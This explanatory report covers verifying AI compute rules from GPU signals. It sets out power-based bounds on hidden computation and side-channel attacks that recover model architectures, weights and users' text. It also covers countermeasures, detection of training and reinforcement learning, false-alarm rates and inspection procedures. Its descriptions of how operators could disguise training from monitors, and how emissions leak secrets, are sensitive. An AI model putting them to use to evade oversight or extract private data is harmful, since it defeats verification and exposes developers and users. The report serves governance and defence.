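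Re-running also requires access to the operator's code, model and data. Baker and colleagues would re-run the work on a secure cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier learns whether the work complies but not what it contains. The operator could still submit one set of work for checking and run another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this by requiring the operator to show that its declared work matches fingerprints of the data centre's traffic, an approach similar to Cankaya's. If this worked perfectly, it would also rule out undeclared work, and the power reading would serve mainly as an independent check.

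At their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 A100s could perform about 10^26 operations in a year. If the same bound held for every chip, a β* of 1.16 would allow up to roughly 1.1 × 10^26 hidden operations, more than the threshold in the former US executive order. A β* of 0.34 would allow 3.3 × 10^25, more than the EU's threshold of 10^25. Even a β* of 0.059 would allow 6 × 10^24, six times the size at which the proposed treaty on superintelligence would ban training runs.

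### Why detecting the kind of work is easier

These bounds are weak even though the classifiers are highly accurate, because estimating how much computation ran requires the verifier to convert energy into operations, at a rate the operator can change. Recognising training only requires finding a pattern in how the power changes over time.

Gargiulo and Kulp's current-probe classifier ignores how large the current is. An operator who halves the energy per operation greatly changes an estimate of computation based on power, but the chip still has to pause its heavy arithmetic to update the weights. The facility-wide tracker that Kimpson and colleagues designed likewise follows the rhythm of training steps, not the total power.

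Conversely, a verifier can be certain that a chip is training without knowing how many operations it performed. The rhythm of the power reading shows how often the model's weights change, but not how much arithmetic each step involves.

Using both kinds of evidence should make cheating harder, because an operator would have to defeat both tests at once. An operator who matches the total energy still has to fit hidden work around the declared work, and that may change the pattern. Kimpson's signature check detected this kind of time-sharing on one GPU, but nobody has tested such a detector on schedules designed to match the energy of the declared work.

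### What the measurements leave out

All the measurements come from one GPU model, in one cluster with one version of NVIDIA's driver. The formula applies to other chips, but the verifier would need to measure the energy use again for each chip and number format. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), a B200, like the A100, performs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point ones. One version of the newer B300 is 15 times slower with 8-bit integers than with the 16-bit format, but it is still twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with the 16-bit format. The A100's tensor cores don't support 8-bit floating-point numbers.

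Even for the A100, 1.16 isn't a guaranteed maximum. The clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz while the researchers measured the energy used by declared work. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a study of GPU power, ran another version of the A100 at 510 to 1,410 MHz. An operator who used more of that range could make the energy per operation more uncertain and perhaps reduce the energy that hidden work needs, which would raise the bound.

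The energy readings also came from the GPU's own counter. An external meter would avoid relying on the operator's chip, but its readings would include power-conversion losses and perhaps the cooling system. Another 10 watts of uncertainty per GPU would raise the bound of 1.16 by about 0.03, but the 0.059 figure by a fifth.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham don't give a version of the bound for many GPUs on one meter. The operator of a large facility can choose how to divide the declared work among its chips and which number formats each one uses. How much more computation the operator could hide that way is an open question.

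## Recovering the architecture of the model

A model's size and architecture largely determine how many operations it needs to process a token. A verifier who could infer the architecture from a chip's signals could better estimate hidden computation and check whether the chip was running the model its operator declared. Most of the evidence that this is possible comes from security researchers who showed how a competitor could steal a model's design.

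A neural network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each layer does and how large it is. In an image-recognition network, many layers are convolutions, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. In a language model, nearly every layer consists of attention, which relates the tokens to each other, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Attention is split into several heads that run in parallel. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The architecture doesn't include the weights, so two models with the same architecture can behave very differently.

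### Why layers leave a pattern

A GPU works through a layer in steps, such as a convolution followed by a simple operation on each result. A step usually needs the previous step's results, so the GPU waits for all its units to finish before starting the next one, and its power drops briefly while it waits. A convolution keeps the arithmetic units busy for longer than a simple operation does, and a larger layer generally takes longer than a smaller one of the same type. The power trace therefore looks like a row of blocks of different heights and lengths, separated by dips.

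A language model repeats the same group of blocks in each layer. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar et al., 2026) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. The recording of a single generated token shows the model's 16 layers one after another.

To recover an unknown architecture, an observer first records a similar chip running many known networks and logs when each step runs. A classifier trained on these recordings labels each moment of a new recording with a type of step, which divides the recording into layers. Other models then estimate the dimensions of each layer from the length and shape of its segment. Finally, the observer adjusts the estimates so that neighbouring layers fit together, because a layer that produces 512 numbers must feed into one that accepts 512.

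### A three-dollar sensor on a power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered a model's architecture using a $3 magnetic sensor. They placed it within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. They ran no software of their own on the target machine, but they had to submit the input and know its size. They also needed batches of roughly 64 to 96 images to keep the GPU busy enough for a clear signal.

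The classifier was trained on 500 networks with about 71,000 steps in total. On a Titan V, a GPU from 2017, it correctly labelled 96.8 percent of the moments in the test recordings. This figure is high because convolutions take up most of the time and are easy to recognise. The classifier did much worse on short or rare steps.

A stricter measure is the edit distance (the number of steps to add, remove or change to correct the recovered sequence) divided by the true number of steps. This ratio averaged 0.118, and the recovered sequence was exactly right for 40 of the 64 test networks.

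The estimated dimensions of the convolutional layers were 96 to 97 percent accurate, but even a few errors can produce a network that couldn't run. Maia and colleagues therefore used integer programming, a method for finding the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of rules. If x* is the initial estimate of a dimension and x its final value, the program minimises

Σ (x − x*)²

over all the layers. One of the rules concerns the width of the image that a convolution produces:

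output width = ⌊(input width + 2 × padding − filter width) / stride⌋ + 1.

Padding is the border added on each side, stride is how far the filter moves each time, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the input is 224 wide and the stride is 2. The first estimates are 6.6 for the filter, 3.2 for the padding and 110.4 for the output, while the estimate for the next layer's input is 113.1. The last two numbers have to be equal, and Maia and colleagues also assume that filter widths are odd. The closest solution is a filter of 7, padding of 3, and a width of 112 for both the output and the next input. (The numbers are invented, but the rules are real.)

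The method worked almost as well on a second GPU of the same model in another computer. When the fitting data came only from other GPU models, accuracy ranged from 61 to 94 percent, depending on how similar those GPUs were to the target.

Most earlier attacks worked on simpler networks or needed closer access. CSI-NN (2019) recovered small networks from the emissions of microcontrollers. According to Maia and colleagues, attacks of this type handled at most 23 layers and could require opening the chip's package. DeepSniffer (2020) targeted GPUs, using emissions and memory traffic, but chose layer dimensions from preset lists instead of estimating them.

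### An antenna several metres away

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used an antenna outside the computer's case, whereas a sensor on the power cable has to be inside it. Parts of a GPU, such as the memory clock, constantly emit radio waves, and their strength changes as the model reads and writes memory.

Radio recordings are laborious to collect and label, so Xiao and colleagues first trained their system on logs of memory activity from 2,300 networks, then refined it with radio recordings of 260 more. They tested it on another 260, all on five consumer GPUs. From a metre away, the system labelled 97.6 percent of moments correctly and got 94.0 percent of the layer dimensions right. Labelling accuracy fell to 86.7 percent at five metres and 42.3 percent at seven, but a concrete wall made little difference.

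The system was trained on the types of layer in the test networks but not on the networks themselves, so its result is much stronger than picking a model from a list. The recovered layouts still contained errors. Their average edit distance from the true layouts was 0.14, and 0.20 for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. On the same recordings, Maia and colleagues' method labelled 87.1 percent of moments correctly but had an edit distance of 0.49, which shows that a modest number of wrong labels can make the recovered layout very inaccurate.

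The system was less accurate on software or hardware that it hadn't been fitted to. When Xiao and colleagues fitted it to networks running in PyTorch and tested it on TensorFlow, another AI framework, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent. Fitting it to both frameworks recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they fitted it to one generation of GPU and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 70.5 percent.

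### Recognising a model from slow readings

Some attacks need no sensor, because software on a shared GPU can take the readings. Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018) and Leaky DNN (2020) used spy programs on the same GPU as the target. DeepTheft (2024) used power readings but also needed a program on the target's machine. NVIDIA has since restricted access to the detailed counters that Leaky DNN relied on, but ordinary users can often still read a GPU's power and temperature.

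*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used power and temperature readings to identify language models running on an A40, a data-centre GPU. Cloud providers can divide such a GPU among customers, but these sensors cover the whole chip, so one customer's readings include the effects of another's work. Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven readings a second for two minutes while the GPU ran one of eight public models from four families. Their classifier identified the correct family 89 percent of the time on average.

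It then identified the number of attention heads or layers with 100 percent accuracy, but it only had to choose among four known models in one family and between two in another. The same models appeared in both the fitting and test data. Seven readings a second is too slow to distinguish individual layers, so the classifier can recognise a familiar model but can't work out the architecture of an unfamiliar one.

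Other shared readings can also reveal which model is running. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Veiled Pathways that recognises language models from PCIe traffic, one of the nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's training detector. *PAGE404* (2026) uses delays in moving memory between the CPU and GPU, including the burst of activity when a model loads. Its classifier was trained on recordings from one cloud and tested on recordings from another, which is a harder test than splitting recordings from a single machine into training and test sets.

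### Weights and text

Recovering the weights is much harder than recovering the architecture, because there are billions of them and each affects the signal very slightly. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted weights of a two-layer network from its calculations on tensor cores, but only with a probe directly above the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU.

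Horvath and colleagues also recorded an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, running Llama 3.2 1B, from a metre away and through glass. To test whether the weights affected the emissions, they assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and searched for the last among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top. The model has more than a billion weights, and they say the attack isn't yet practical at this distance. To steal a model fine-tuned with LoRA, a thief who already had the base model would need only the weights that LoRA adds, which are far fewer.

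Users' text may be easier to steal, especially with mixture-of-experts models. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, in which the router in each of 24 layers picks 4 of 32 experts. There are 35,960 possible combinations, so each layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits of information. All 24 layers could carry up to 363 bits per token, although Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the real figure is at most 206. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes fewer than 18 bits.

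Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages from the choices alone. It first needed 100 million tokens of text paired with the same model's choices. Nuriyev and Kulp got the choices from the software instead of measuring them. *MoEcho* (2025) measured such choices for DeepSeek-V2 Lite on an A6000, a workstation GPU, with an error rate of 3.4 percent. That attack used performance counters and a shared part of the GPU's memory system, so it required software on the same machine. Neither study shows that a probe on a supply cable could read the choices.

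Alhalawani and colleagues did recover text from physical emissions, but from the Raspberry Pi's processor instead of a GPU. With a probe against the circuit board, they identified with 97.2 percent accuracy which of 50 health- and privacy-related words the model was generating. They had recorded each word more than 2,400 times beforehand. For words they hadn't recorded, the correct token was among the top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67 percent of cases.

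### Frontier systems and training

In all the experiments on layers and weights, the target model ran on a single processor. The language models were also small by current standards, with no more than about three billion weights in Chaudhuri and colleagues' tests. A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so its developer splits individual layers across several GPUs and puts different groups of layers on different machines. A sensor on one GPU would detect only slices of some layers. To work out the full dimensions, the observer would have to know how the developer divided the model.

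A sensor on each power cable may make it manageable to pick out the right GPU's signal. Maia and colleagues had no trouble separating the signals of several GPUs in one computer as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. An antenna would receive all the GPUs' signals at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating them with several antennas but leave this to future work.

Developers also fuse steps, so the GPU performs two or more in one routine without a pause between them. Xiao and colleagues handled this by adding labels for the fused steps, and accuracy fell only slightly. An observer can't add such labels for private software without examples of how it fuses steps.

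Batching is another difficulty. In a commercial service, the mix of requests keeps changing, so the same layer takes a different amount of time from one pass to the next. The experiments used much more regular work. Horvath and colleagues, for example, filled each batch with copies of a single input. But a language model runs the same layers thousands of times an hour, so an observer could combine many passes to reduce the noise.

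Leaky DNN recovered the layers of networks during training, but it needed a spy program on the same GPU. The experiments with the magnetic sensor and the antenna covered only inference. Maia and colleagues thought their method might extend to training if the observer ignored the backward pass, and that the many repetitions in training might improve it, but they didn't test this. Tang and colleagues' classifier worked on training jobs, but it only had to choose among known designs. Gargiulo and Kulp report only how well a current probe identifies the class of work, but they have published recordings of seventeen models during training and inference, so other researchers could test how well it identifies the model.

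### Confirming a declared model

A verifier has an easier task than a thief. The operator has declared which model is running, so the verifier only needs to compare the signal with one expected pattern, and it can ask for example recordings from the same chips and software.

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues distinguished 15 known image-recognition networks on a Jetson Nano, an older relative of the Orin Nano. Closely related networks produced similar patterns but took different amounts of time, so a single recording was enough to tell them apart. However, Horváth and colleagues assumed that the network was one of the 15, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did with their eight models. Neither study measured how often an undeclared model would pass for the declared one, which a verifier also needs to know.

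A verifier would also learn little about the weights from a match. For each of the 15 designs, Horváth and colleagues made several copies with different random weights and trained their classifier to give every copy of a design the same label. A verifier using such a classifier couldn't tell an approved model from a version the operator had secretly fine-tuned. The check could still catch an operator who declared a small model and ran a much larger one.

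The architecture could also help with the two estimates that power readings leave open. A verifier who knows the layers and their dimensions can calculate the arithmetic per token. Horvath and colleagues could see each pass through the model in the emissions, and in ordinary decoding each pass produces one token per request in the batch. A verifier who also knew the batch size could count the tokens served and compare the total with the operator's declaration. However, batch size is hard to infer from the signal, because larger batches took longer but not in proportion to their size.

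### Slower sampling

A sensor that can do all this is a danger to the operator, because a developer may consider the architecture a trade secret and its customers expect their prompts to stay private. One way to limit the danger is to record the signal too slowly to capture the details.

The sampling rates that researchers have tested with the current probe aren't low enough to clearly protect a model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well at 38,000 samples a second, and Maia and colleagues needed only 47,000 to recover whole architectures. Maia and colleagues tested older networks on older GPUs, so the same rate might reveal less on an H200.

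A rough calculation suggests how much slower the sensor would have to be. For each decode step, an H200 must read the model's weights from memory, which takes at least 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 14 billion weights. If the model has 40 layers, each takes about 0.15 milliseconds. At 38,000 samples a second, the sensor would take five or six readings per layer. At 200 samples a second, one reading would cover most of a decode step, but the sensor would still take about eight readings during a 40-millisecond optimizer update.

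Training and prefill process many more tokens at once than decoding does, so each layer takes longer. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of a 14-billion-weight model, the forward pass must have taken very roughly 5 milliseconds per layer, so a few hundred readings a second might be enough to count the layers. Nobody has tested how well the probe would separate training from inference at such low rates.

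Reading NVML counters once a second is far too slow to show layers, but it is enough to detect training accurately. Rahman and Tajdari point out that reading the counters requires no access to code, weights or data, but Chaudhuri and colleagues' results show that readings only seven times as frequent can distinguish known models.

Slow readings can also reveal something about users under special conditions. Fu and colleagues read the total power of an A100 every 20 milliseconds while it ran a mixture-of-experts model that keeps a compressed memory of each conversation. This memory affects which experts the router chooses, and so how long the GPU takes to process a given text. They sent the same public text to many conversations and compared the processing times to estimate the ages of 60 invented users. The average error was 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age.

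That is a small gain, and the attack required many requests to each user's stored conversation. A verifier who only recorded power could not make these requests. But the timing differences averaged about a second in one test, so readings taken once a second might capture some of them.

### Processing on site

The alternative is to let the sensor record quickly but keep the recordings inside the facility. A computer next to the sensor runs the classifier, deletes the recording and reports only the result.

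This strictly limits what can leak through the reports. A monitor that reports one of three classes every five seconds can send at most about 3.4 kilobytes a day, or a page or two of text, even if someone has secretly programmed it to leak information. A single yes-or-no answer per day would carry one bit. Baker and colleagues add that an operator who knows which tests the verifier will run can predict some of the results and check that the device sends nothing else. They also warn that the device could leak information through its wiring or by radio, so the operator would want to inspect and shield it.

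*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., 2026) applies a similar principle to network traffic by having the verifier check samples of the fingerprinted data in a facility designed to protect their contents. A gateway removes hidden signals from the traffic's timing and electrical properties. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest materials.

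Deleting the recordings prevents the verifier from rechecking them when researchers discover a new way to disguise a workload. The two sides could instead keep the recordings in a sealed store that neither can open alone, but the operator would have to trust the seal for as long as the secrets mattered. On-site processing also gives the operator a chance to study the classifier, unless the device can hide it without arousing suspicion.

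### Countermeasures and their costs

Operators can also make the signals less informative. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have measured the costs of very few.

| Countermeasure | Effect | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding useless steps to the model | The classifier labels the steps correctly, but the recovered layout is wrong | Delay grows in proportion to the added work | Maia and colleagues |
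| Running other work on the same GPU | Hides the model once the other work uses about 45–50% of the GPU | More power, possibly a shorter life for the GPU | Maia and colleagues |
| Processing one input at a time | Leaves the signal too weak for the $3 sensor | Loses the efficiency of batching | Maia and colleagues |
| Radio noise | A Wi-Fi router one metre away lowered labelling accuracy by 8.7 percentage points | Jamming the whole band would disrupt Wi-Fi | Xiao and colleagues |
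| Metal shielding | Should block reception at a distance, but not a probe inside the machine | Not measured | Horvath and colleagues |
| Restricting power and temperature readings to administrators | Stops other customers from reading them | Customers lose detailed readings | Chaudhuri and colleagues |
| Equalising the experts' work or adding randomness to the router | Not measured | More computation or worse answers | Nuriyev and Kulp |

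NVIDIA responded to Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable telemetry in security-sensitive settings, such as confidential computing and GPUs divided among customers. Fu and colleagues likewise urge cloud providers to treat a shared GPU's total power as private customer data. A monitoring scheme based on NVML counters would need an exception to these restrictions, with a protected channel that gives the readings only to the verifier.

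Many of the other countermeasures would hinder the verifier as well as the thief. Useless steps and background work change the same patterns that training detectors rely on, and an operator could say it added them to protect its design. Shielding is easier to reconcile with verification, because a metal enclosure around the machines would keep their emissions from reaching an antenna in the corridor but wouldn't affect a current probe inside the enclosure.

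## Deciding whether the signals reveal AI research, and what an alarm proves

A detector may show that a chip is probably training a model, but not why. This matters if a rule restricts AI research, because the same GPU work can serve research or many other purposes. When Jain and colleagues grouped 18 GPU programs by power use and performance, they found programs from different fields with similar profiles. A verifier therefore has to break research down into the kinds of work it involves and check whether the signals can identify any of them.

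### How research appears on the chips

| Research activity | How it would appear | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining run | Training, with a shared rhythm across many chips | Detectors on up to eight GPUs and on simulated facility power |
| Many small experiments | Short training runs between idling, data loading and evaluation | Single small runs, but not a cluster full of them |
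| Fine-tuning | Training | Detectors on full fine-tuning and LoRA |
| Reinforcement learning | Inference and training, in turn or on separate chips | Power measurements, but no detector |
| Evaluations | Inference, often in large batches | Only evaluations during a training run |
| Synthetic data generation | Inference, mostly decode | Ordinary inference, but not this use of it |
| Agents that write and test code | Inference, plus any jobs the agents start | No specific test |

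Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, is the easiest to recognise. Small experiments should also look like training when the verifier has readings from each GPU. Many of Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs were about the size of a small research project, such as fitting an image classifier to a standard dataset. A building's meter is less suitable for detecting small experiments, because hundreds of small jobs have no common rhythm.

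Evaluations test a model on a set of questions, and synthetic data generation produces text for training another model. Both use the same forward passes as a chatbot. Kimpson added evaluations to some training runs, but no published power traces seem to cover bulk evaluation on its own, or a cluster that runs only small experiments.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a more serious omission, because it can use a lot of computation. According to a figure cited in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), turning the open language model Olmo 3 32B into a reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as making the version that only follows instructions. This was largely because the model had to generate so many answers. Yet neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their training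 runs.

In the version that Sharma and colleagues studied, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and the software grades them. The GPUs then process the answers again to calculate how likely the model was to produce each token. Finally, the GPUs update the weights and copy them to the software that generates the next answers.

Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed this reinforcement learning cycle for a model with 32 billion weights. Generation took 49 percent of the average step, and 58 percent when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. Even a perfect detector would therefore label about half the run as inference. This hardly matters if the same GPUs do both generation and training, because the other half of the run would still produce far more flags than a workload that is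 only inference.

A training run is harder to recognize when generation and training run on separate GPUs. In the H100 layouts of this kind that Sharma and colleagues tested, between a fifth and a third of the GPUs only generated answers. A verifier who could monitor only those GPUs would find inference, even though they were part of a training run.

The weight transfers might reveal such GPUs. A copy of a 30-billion-weight model takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the generating GPUs need new weights after each update. In one layout, they pause partway through generating answers, load the weights, rebuild their key-value caches and continue. An ordinary chatbot service has little reason to replace its model so often. But nobody has tested this as a signal, and NVML counters don't measure the traffic between GPUs.

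Idle time is a weaker clue. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes real training jobs in which GPUs had to wait for the longest answer before the next update, and reports that the first GPU to finish stood idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase. A public service would normally give that GPU another request. But a bulk evaluation also ends with some GPUs waiting for the last answers, so this pattern shows only that the work came in a batch.

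Sharma and colleagues' software saves energy by lowering the GPUs' clock speed separately for generation and training. It reduced energy per training token by up to 16.9 percent. Lowering the clock speed was also one of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises, but a verifier can't treat it as evidence of cheating because an operator may do it only to save energy.

### Research done by agents

An AI agent works on a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. On the GPU that runs the model, reading a file is mostly prefill and writing code is mostly decode. The agent may then test the code on ordinary processors or start a training experiment on other GPUs.

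OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. When people do this work, they need accelerators mainly for the experiments and some of the analysis, whereas AI agents use them for inference in every phase. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, with an agent-workday defined as eight hours of running time.

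Agents have since taken on a substantial share of the research tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published in November. Agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The researchers who used agents most ran up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

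All of this would look like serving customers. A customer might ask an agent to fix a shop's website while a researcher asks the same model to fix a training program. The prompts differ, but the chip's power and memory use may not. A verifier might learn to recognise the long prompts and short replies typical of coding agents, but that would only identify programming, and most customers' programming is unrelated to AI research.

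A large change in research priorities can leave total chip use almost unchanged. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computing environments. The following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A verifier who measured only the total amount of reinforcement learning would probably have missed the change.

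### Permitted and forbidden training

A rule that bans new models but allows fine-tuning creates a different problem, because full fine-tuning repeats the same step as training from scratch and the published detectors don't try to separate the two. Gargiulo and Kulp's training examples all came from existing models, and Wang and colleagues likewise used fine-tuning to represent training in general in their power dataset. A detector fitted to such data can raise an alarm when a customer is adapting a model to legal documents, which the rule may allow.

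The signals also don't show whether the training produced anything. Kimpson's signature check flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, and discarding updates made no difference in the facility simulations either. An operator might discard them for an ordinary reason, such as measuring the speed of new hardware or testing a program before a long run. An alarm is therefore evidence that a training process ran, and the verifier needs other evidence to show that a new model exists.

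### How often a flag is right

When 1 percent of GPUs are training, only about one in four of the flags from Rahman and Tajdari's detector is correct. Among 10,000 GPUs, one round of readings would give 402 flags, 99 of them correct and 303 false. In general, if b is the share of GPUs that are training, d the detection rate (here 98.9 percent) and f the false-alarm rate (here 3.06 percent), the share of correct flags is

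bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

This share depends heavily on b, which the verifier doesn't know:

| GPUs that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

The total number of flags is some evidence of training, since 402 is clearly more than the 306 expected from an honest facility. But this comparison requires a precise false-alarm rate for the facility being monitored. If its ordinary work triggered false alarms 4 percent of the time, it would produce 400 flags without any training.

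#### Checking the same GPU again

The verifier can wait for more readings before acting. If errors occur independently, the chance that an honest GPU is flagged in two separate windows is only 0.0306², or about 0.09 percent. The verifier would then have 98 correct double flags and 9 false ones, so 91 percent would be correct. With three flags in a row, more than 99 percent would be correct.

But errors tend to repeat, because a GPU may run the same misclassified program for hours. Suppose a third of the 303 false flags come from such programs and the rest are random. After three rounds, almost all the random ones are gone, but about 101 GPUs running misclassified programs are still flagged, alongside 97 that really are training. Only about half of the GPUs flagged all three times are flagged correctly, and further rounds barely help.

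Errors can also cluster by day, and repeating a measurement over five minutes can't remove an error that lasts all day. In Kimpson's recordings, the signature check flagged 0.1 percent of the windows from an idle GPU on one day and 9 percent the next day.

A second sensor may help more than additional readings from the first, provided that it makes different mistakes, but the two might make the same ones. For example, prefill resembles training in its arithmetic intensity, and some classifiers based on supply current have also labelled it as training.

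The verifier can also group the GPUs by job. A hundred training GPUs may all belong to one job, while 300 false flags may come from a few customers' programs. Checking one GPU from each job could settle most cases. A cloud provider already knows which customer is using which GPUs, but an outside inspector would have to get this information from the operator and verify it.

### Setting the threshold

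How suspicious a GPU must look before the verifier acts depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of investigating honest work, M the cost of ignoring real training, and p the probability that the GPU is training. Investigating is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

A cloud provider that wrongly questions a customer wastes staff time and may lose business. If it misses a training run that the customer should have reported, the regulator may still learn of the run from another source. If the provider considers these mistakes equally bad, it should question the customer only when the probability of such a run exceeds 50 percent.

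A treaty inspector may consider a miss much worse, because the hidden model could threaten other countries. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless inquiry, the inspector should act when p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. In the example with 100 training GPUs, a single flag is enough for the inspector, while the provider should wait for a second. (This assumes independent errors. If many false alarms persist, even the second flag may not bring p above 50 percent.)

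The verifier has to adjust the classifier's score for how common training is before using it as p. Rahman and Tajdari describe their score as a calibrated probability, but they gave training and other work equal weight when they fitted the classifier. If only 1 percent of GPUs are training, the verifier has to multiply the score's odds by 1/99. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become 1 to 1, or a probability of 50 percent. The provider in this example should therefore set its score threshold at 0.99, and the inspector at about 0.83.

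The inspector's lower threshold causes more false alarms, and nobody could visit hundreds of GPUs after every round of readings. False accusations could also damage the agreement, and each visit might expose the operator's secrets. These problems are much smaller if the inspector responds to an alarm by first requesting only records.

### From alarm to finding

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. An anomaly leads to an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation, since the operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. Ansari also takes the IAEA as a model, arguing that the hardware should reveal tampering even if it can't prevent all of it.

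The inquiry has to explain different things depending on which detector raised the alarm. An alarm from a classifier means that the work resembles training. An alarm from the signature check means only that the work doesn't resemble what was declared, and a higher score on that check doesn't make training more likely.

Inspectors should first rule out a fault in the sensor or the reference. They can then ask which job was running, who started it and what it produced, and compare the answers with scheduling records, customer accounts and network traffic. A software update, a hardware test or a new type of inference might explain the alarm.

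The most useful test of such an explanation is to run the job again under supervision. If it triggers the same alarm, the explanation becomes much more plausible, and inspectors can add the job to the reference. The match isn't conclusive, though, because hidden training might have produced the same alarm. If the job doesn't trigger the alarm, the operator still has to explain the original one.

Stronger evidence of training would include saved checkpoints, records of falling prediction errors, or weights that changed without a declared reason. To establish a violation, inspectors would also have to show that the rule prohibited this training. The operator could have moved or deleted new weights, so failing to find any doesn't rule out training.

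Evidence can disappear within seconds, before an inspector arrives. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to the AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload. In 2024, they thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. An alarm could trigger a snapshot. Until such a device is in use, inspectors need operators to keep detailed records, and a failure to produce them should itself count as a breach.

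### Which rules the signals could support

| Rule | Support from chip signals | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these chips | Strongest, though disguised LoRA and separate generation chips remain difficult | Trustworthy sensors and inspections after alarms |
| Only declared work | Promising, but tested on only one GPU | A complete list of permitted work and supervised recordings |
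| No training above a certain size | Partial: signals can find a run but not measure it reliably | A register of chips and an account of their working hours |
| No AI research | Weak: signals can reveal some experiments but not their purpose | Access to requests, records and people |

The simplest rule to check is a ban on all training on certain chips, including fine-tuning, because the verifier doesn't have to distinguish fine-tuning from other training or estimate the size of a run. This rule suits chips that an operator has set aside for inference. It would be impractical for a general cloud provider because many of its customers train small models for harmless purposes.

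A rule that allows only declared work also avoids questions of purpose and size, because any undeclared program is a breach, whether or not it involves AI. But if the operator declares that its chips serve coding agents, the rule allows those agents to do AI research unless the declaration limits their tasks.

#### Limits on size

Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting to verify a limit on training size. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, and the verifier checks it to confirm that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a forbidden run. The smallest run forbidden by the proposed treaty on superintelligence (10^24 operations) takes at least 281,000 chip-hours on H100s.

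A facility with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verifier has to account for about 96 percent of them to rule out a forbidden run within that month. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would wrongly flag about 220,000 of those chip-hours. If every flagged hour counted as possible training, an honest facility would reach the limit in less than six weeks. Inspectors would have to clear most of the false alarms for the accounting to work.

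Cloud providers could use records they already keep to calculate an upper limit on how much training each customer has done. Ansari describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This method doesn't distinguish training from other work, so a customer who used the same hours for inference would also receive the warnings.

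#### A ban on research

A ban on AI research would require evidence about what people and agents are trying to do. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rule. They also suggest classifiers that examine requests to a model. These could catch an agent designing a new training method, but they would have to read the requests, which stay private when only telemetry is monitored. Scher and Thiergart also propose models that refuse to help violate an agreement. They think this might work for current models with a few years of development, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

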